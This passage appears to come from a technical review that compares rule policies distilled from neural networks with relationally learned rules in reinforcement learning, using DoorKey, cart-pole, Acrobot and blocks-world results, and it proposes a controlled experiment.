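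Baugh and colleagues prove that once every weight in a neural DNF-MT network is rounded to −6, 0 or 6, the network and its logic program always give the same answer, provided the network takes its facts straight from the environment. An engineer can therefore run the rounded network, which is much faster than a logic engine, and use the program as an exact description of it. The proof doesn't cover the unrounded network. If the engineer runs that network instead, the program can misdescribe it, just as distilled rules can misdescribe a teacher.

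Some agents are designed to leave part of each decision to a neural network. Emunds and colleagues use readable rules to choose between neural skills, because they think rules for individual actions become too complex to read. In one version, no two rules can apply at once, so a reader can trace each choice of skill to a single rule. In another, several rules may apply, and a network chooses among the skills they allow. If a submarine is low on oxygen and an enemy is near, the rules may permit both surfacing and shooting, and the network determines which happens. In both versions, the rules don't specify which way the submarine moves.

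### Both kinds of rules need a vocabulary

Badly chosen concepts can keep a relational agent from learning any good policy, as Coppens and colleagues warn. In the grid with one muddy cell at x = 10, y = 10, an agent might have only two predicates, "the goal is further right" and "the goal is further up". Both are true in most of the grid, and a fixed set of rules has to choose the same action in all of those cells. Always moving right leads into the mud from the ten cells to its left in the same row, and always moving up leads into it from the ten cells below. More training won't help, because the agent can't tell the cell beside the mud from the others.

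A network trained on coordinates would learn to walk around the mud. An agent following rules distilled from that network into the same two predicates would still walk through it, but the network's own policy would be unaffected. Comparing the two policies would show that they differ right beside the mud, which would strongly suggest that the vocabulary lacks a concept. The designer could then add a predicate for mud and extract new rules from the same network, whereas a relational agent would need retraining. Distillation therefore has an advantage if the network will control the agent, or if the designer is still looking for the right concepts. If the rules will control the agent, a poor vocabulary hurts both distilled and relationally learned rules.

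Extracted rules also need meaningful features to be readable. Coppens and colleagues acknowledge that the states in their experiments already made sense to users, since every square in the Mario game has a named content. For states without such names, they suggest keeping a second description in terms that people understand. Somebody has to design that description, which is much the same work that they object to in relational reinforcement learning.

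The requirement is even plainer when the extracted rules are logical. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, learn rules from the recorded decisions of trained agents, but users first have to define predicates for the actions and the main features of the environment. The researchers then measure how well the rules match the agent's behaviour for each action, and use this "activation rate" to find the actions the agent is most confident about. A low rate could also mean that the predicates can't express the agent's reasons.

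A generous vocabulary has its own drawback, because a predicate can contain much of the policy. Hazra and De Raedt trained agents to control traffic lights, with one agent at each intersection. One predicate, highest(X), is true of the lane with the most traffic, and the learned rule gives that lane a green light. By supplying that predicate, the designers had nearly written the rule themselves. The rule does transfer well from five intersections to eight, where it averages −1.02, compared with −1.75 for a plain neural network (the best possible score is about 0).

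### Relational features on DoorKey

To test how much the vocabulary matters, Garrido-Merchán distilled each of fifteen networks into five students of several kinds. The networks had learned DoorKey, the grid task with a key and a locked door, on an 8-by-8 grid. The students all ran on three grid sizes without further training.

One student is an ordered list of first-order clauses. The others are decision trees, two fitted with CART and two with a version of VIPER. One tree of each type uses the same relational features as the clauses, and the other uses absolute coordinates, such as the agent's column. These are average returns over the middle half of the fifteen runs, with median sizes:

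| Policy | 6-by-6 | 8-by-8 (training) | 16-by-16 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 12,038 parameters |
| First-order clauses | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 clauses |
| CART, relational features | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 17 leaves |
| VIPER, relational features | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 leaves |
| CART, coordinates | 0 | 0.612 | 0 | 359 leaves |
| VIPER, coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 leaves |

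(Returns can be higher on a larger grid because MiniGrid, the collection DoorKey belongs to, normally measures the agent's steps against a time limit that grows with the grid.)

The coordinate trees never reach the goal on a new grid size. A test such as "the agent's column is at least 5" picks out a different part of the room when the room changes. The trees also do much worse than the other students on the training grid, despite having over 350 leaves, although the paper's introduction describes them as matching on that grid.

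The trees with relational features transfer about as well as the clauses. Garrido-Merchán concludes that transfer depends on the relational features, and that it hardly matters whether a tree or a logic program uses them. But variables probably help keep the program short. A single clause can select whichever action comes next on the way to the goal, while a tree needs separate leaves for turning left, turning right and moving forward.

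The network transfers as well, so the clauses didn't add an ability that it lacked. They kept one that the coordinate trees lost.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the relations themselves. One of the relational features is a handwritten shortest-path search, like path_to in the two-room program, so the students that use it don't have to learn how to move. Testing trees given only relative positions, such as "the key is two cells ahead", would show how much of the transfer depends on this search.

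Here is the list from the first run, in words:

```
1. IF there is a path to the goal THEN take its next step
2. IF facing the key THEN pick it up
3. IF facing the door AND carrying the key THEN toggle the door
4. IF facing the door THEN toggle the door
5. IF there is a path to the key THEN take its next step
6. IF there is a path to the door THEN take its next step
7. IF the cell ahead is blocked THEN turn right
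8. OTHERWISE toggle
```

The strategy is easy to follow, and its flaws are easy to see. Rule 3 has no effect, because rule 4 does the same thing without the extra condition. Rule 4 also looks like a mistake, because an agent that faces the locked door before it has the key will keep trying to open it until time runs out. Rule lists with this mistake would do worse on small grids, where an agent is more likely to face the door by chance. This may partly explain why the clauses score slightly below the relational trees on the training grid but always reach the goal on the largest one.

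### Cart-pole, which has no objects

Garrido-Merchán ran a similar comparison on cart-pole and Acrobot. Their states are a few physical measurements, so there are no objects for variables to refer to, and the clauses become ordinary lists of threshold tests. All the students trained with DAgger. Garrido-Merchán made lists at six resolutions, from 2 to 12 intervals per feature, and averaged the differences in return between the lists and each rival:

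| Rival student | Cart-pole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| CART tree | −78.5 | −15.0 |
| VIPER-style tree | −76.2 | −14.0 |
| Rule set in the style of Coppens and colleagues | +59.0 | +62.6 |

The lists did worse than both trees in all fifteen runs on cart-pole and in all fifteen on Acrobot, although Garrido-Merchán calls the Acrobot result a match.

The average makes the better cart-pole lists look worse than they are. The nine-rule list that scored only about 210 to the network's 490 comes from the coarsest setting, with two intervals per feature. If the trees did about as well as the network, this setting alone accounts for about 47 of the 78.5 points, since (490 − 210) / 6 ≈ 47. With three intervals, a list of about 34 rules scored 473. Using twelve intervals raised the score to 480 but lengthened the list to about 120 rules.

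Garrido-Merchán attributes the remaining gap to the form of the list, which can't reuse a test in several branches as a tree does. That can't be the whole explanation, because writing one rule for each leaf turns any tree into an ordered list. The paper also proves that a list can assign any action to any cell of its threshold grid. But a rule in that proof may need up to two conditions per feature, or eight for cart-pole, and the search adds at most three to a clause. This limit and the greedy search seem at least as likely to explain the gap.

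Garrido-Merchán also tried placing the thresholds where a tree would put them. This lowered the cart-pole return by 47.6 on average but raised the Acrobot return by 19.0, more than the gap to either tree. The paper concludes that better thresholds don't close the gap, which is true of cart-pole but doubtful for Acrobot.

Two of the rivals only approximate the methods they represent. The teachers had no Q-values, so the VIPER-style tree weights each state by the gap between the network's two highest action scores. The rule set combines its rules by voting, whereas Coppens and colleagues apply theirs in order, so the results are weak evidence against their original method.

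### Size and transfer side by side

This table compares distilled rules with rules learned from reward. Only rows with the same letter can be ranked against each other, because rows with different letters come from tasks with different rewards, actions and predicates. Each pair of returns shows the rules first, then a neural network on the same task.

| Group | System and task | Source of the rules | Rules | Most conditions in a published rule | Return on the training task | Return after a change |
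|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Garrido-Merchán, DoorKey | Distilled | 9 | 2 | 0.950 / 0.966 | 0.988 / 0.978 (larger grid) |
| B | Coppens and colleagues, Mario | Distilled | 10, plus refinements | 7 | About equal after refinement | Not tested |
| C | DERRL, blocks world | Reward | 2 | 3 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.92 / −0.21 (more blocks) |
| C | NLRL, run by Hazra and De Raedt, blocks world | Reward | 4 | 2 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.51 / −0.21 (more blocks) |
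| D | NLRL, run by Jiang and Luo, stacking blocks | Reward | 5 | 2 | 0.910 / 0.940 | 0.828 / −0.980 (more blocks) |

Both approaches can produce short rule lists on small tasks. After a change, the rules learned from reward beat the networks by a much larger margin than the distilled rules do, but this is mainly because the networks in groups C and D fail and the one in group A doesn't. The larger margin is therefore not evidence that learning from reward makes rules transfer better.

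Both tasks are called DoorKey, but DERRL's training score of 0.80 and the clauses' 0.950 measure different things. Hazra and De Raedt's agent has ready-made actions for moving around and earns 1 for success however long it takes, while Garrido-Merchán's agents lose reward for every step.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to compare a distiller with a relational learner on the same task with the same predicates. The closest is a test of NUDGE with and without a network to select its rules. The network-selected rules did better, but both versions then trained their weights on reward. The test therefore shows that a network helps find rules, but not whether rules that only copy a network would beat rules learned from reward.

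The taxi game that Baugh and colleagues used also comes close to a direct comparison, because they tried to train the same kind of rule model both by copying a network and by learning from reward, and only copying worked. With unsuitable training settings, an agent learning from reward would drive around until the 200-step limit without picking up or dropping off the passenger, for a return of −200. But this is a single task, and the model received only a number for each state, with no objects or relations.

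A direct comparison could work like this:

1. Choose a task that both methods can handle, such as the blocks world, and give both the same objects, predicates and actions. Set the same limits on the number and length of the rules.
2. Train a network and extract clauses from it with DAgger. Separately, train rules on reward, as DERRL does.
3. Allow both methods the same total number of steps in the environment, including those that train the network.
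4. Remove any weights and let the plain rules act, on the training task and on larger versions of it.
5. Repeat the whole experiment with a useful predicate missing.

The step count matters because a distiller uses most of its experience before it starts extracting rules. In Garrido-Merchán's two-room task, each fully trained network needed between 369,000 and 451,000 steps. A relational learner might find good rules in fewer steps, or it might get stuck as the taxi agent did.

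Removing a predicate would directly test Coppens and colleagues' argument. If they are right, the relational learner's return should fall while the network's stays high. The distilled rules' return might fall just as far, since they must use the same reduced vocabulary. If it fell less, the trained network would be helping the search make better use of the remaining predicates.

A network that receives exact positions has information that the relational learner lacks, so researchers should also train a control network that receives only the predicates. If distillation does better only when the network receives positions, the extra information probably explains the advantage.

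The two methods could earn similar returns with different strategies. Veronese and colleagues measure how far two sets of logical rules differ in wording and in meaning, and use these measures to compare agents and stages of training. The same measures could also show how far the distilled rules differ from the ones learned from reward.
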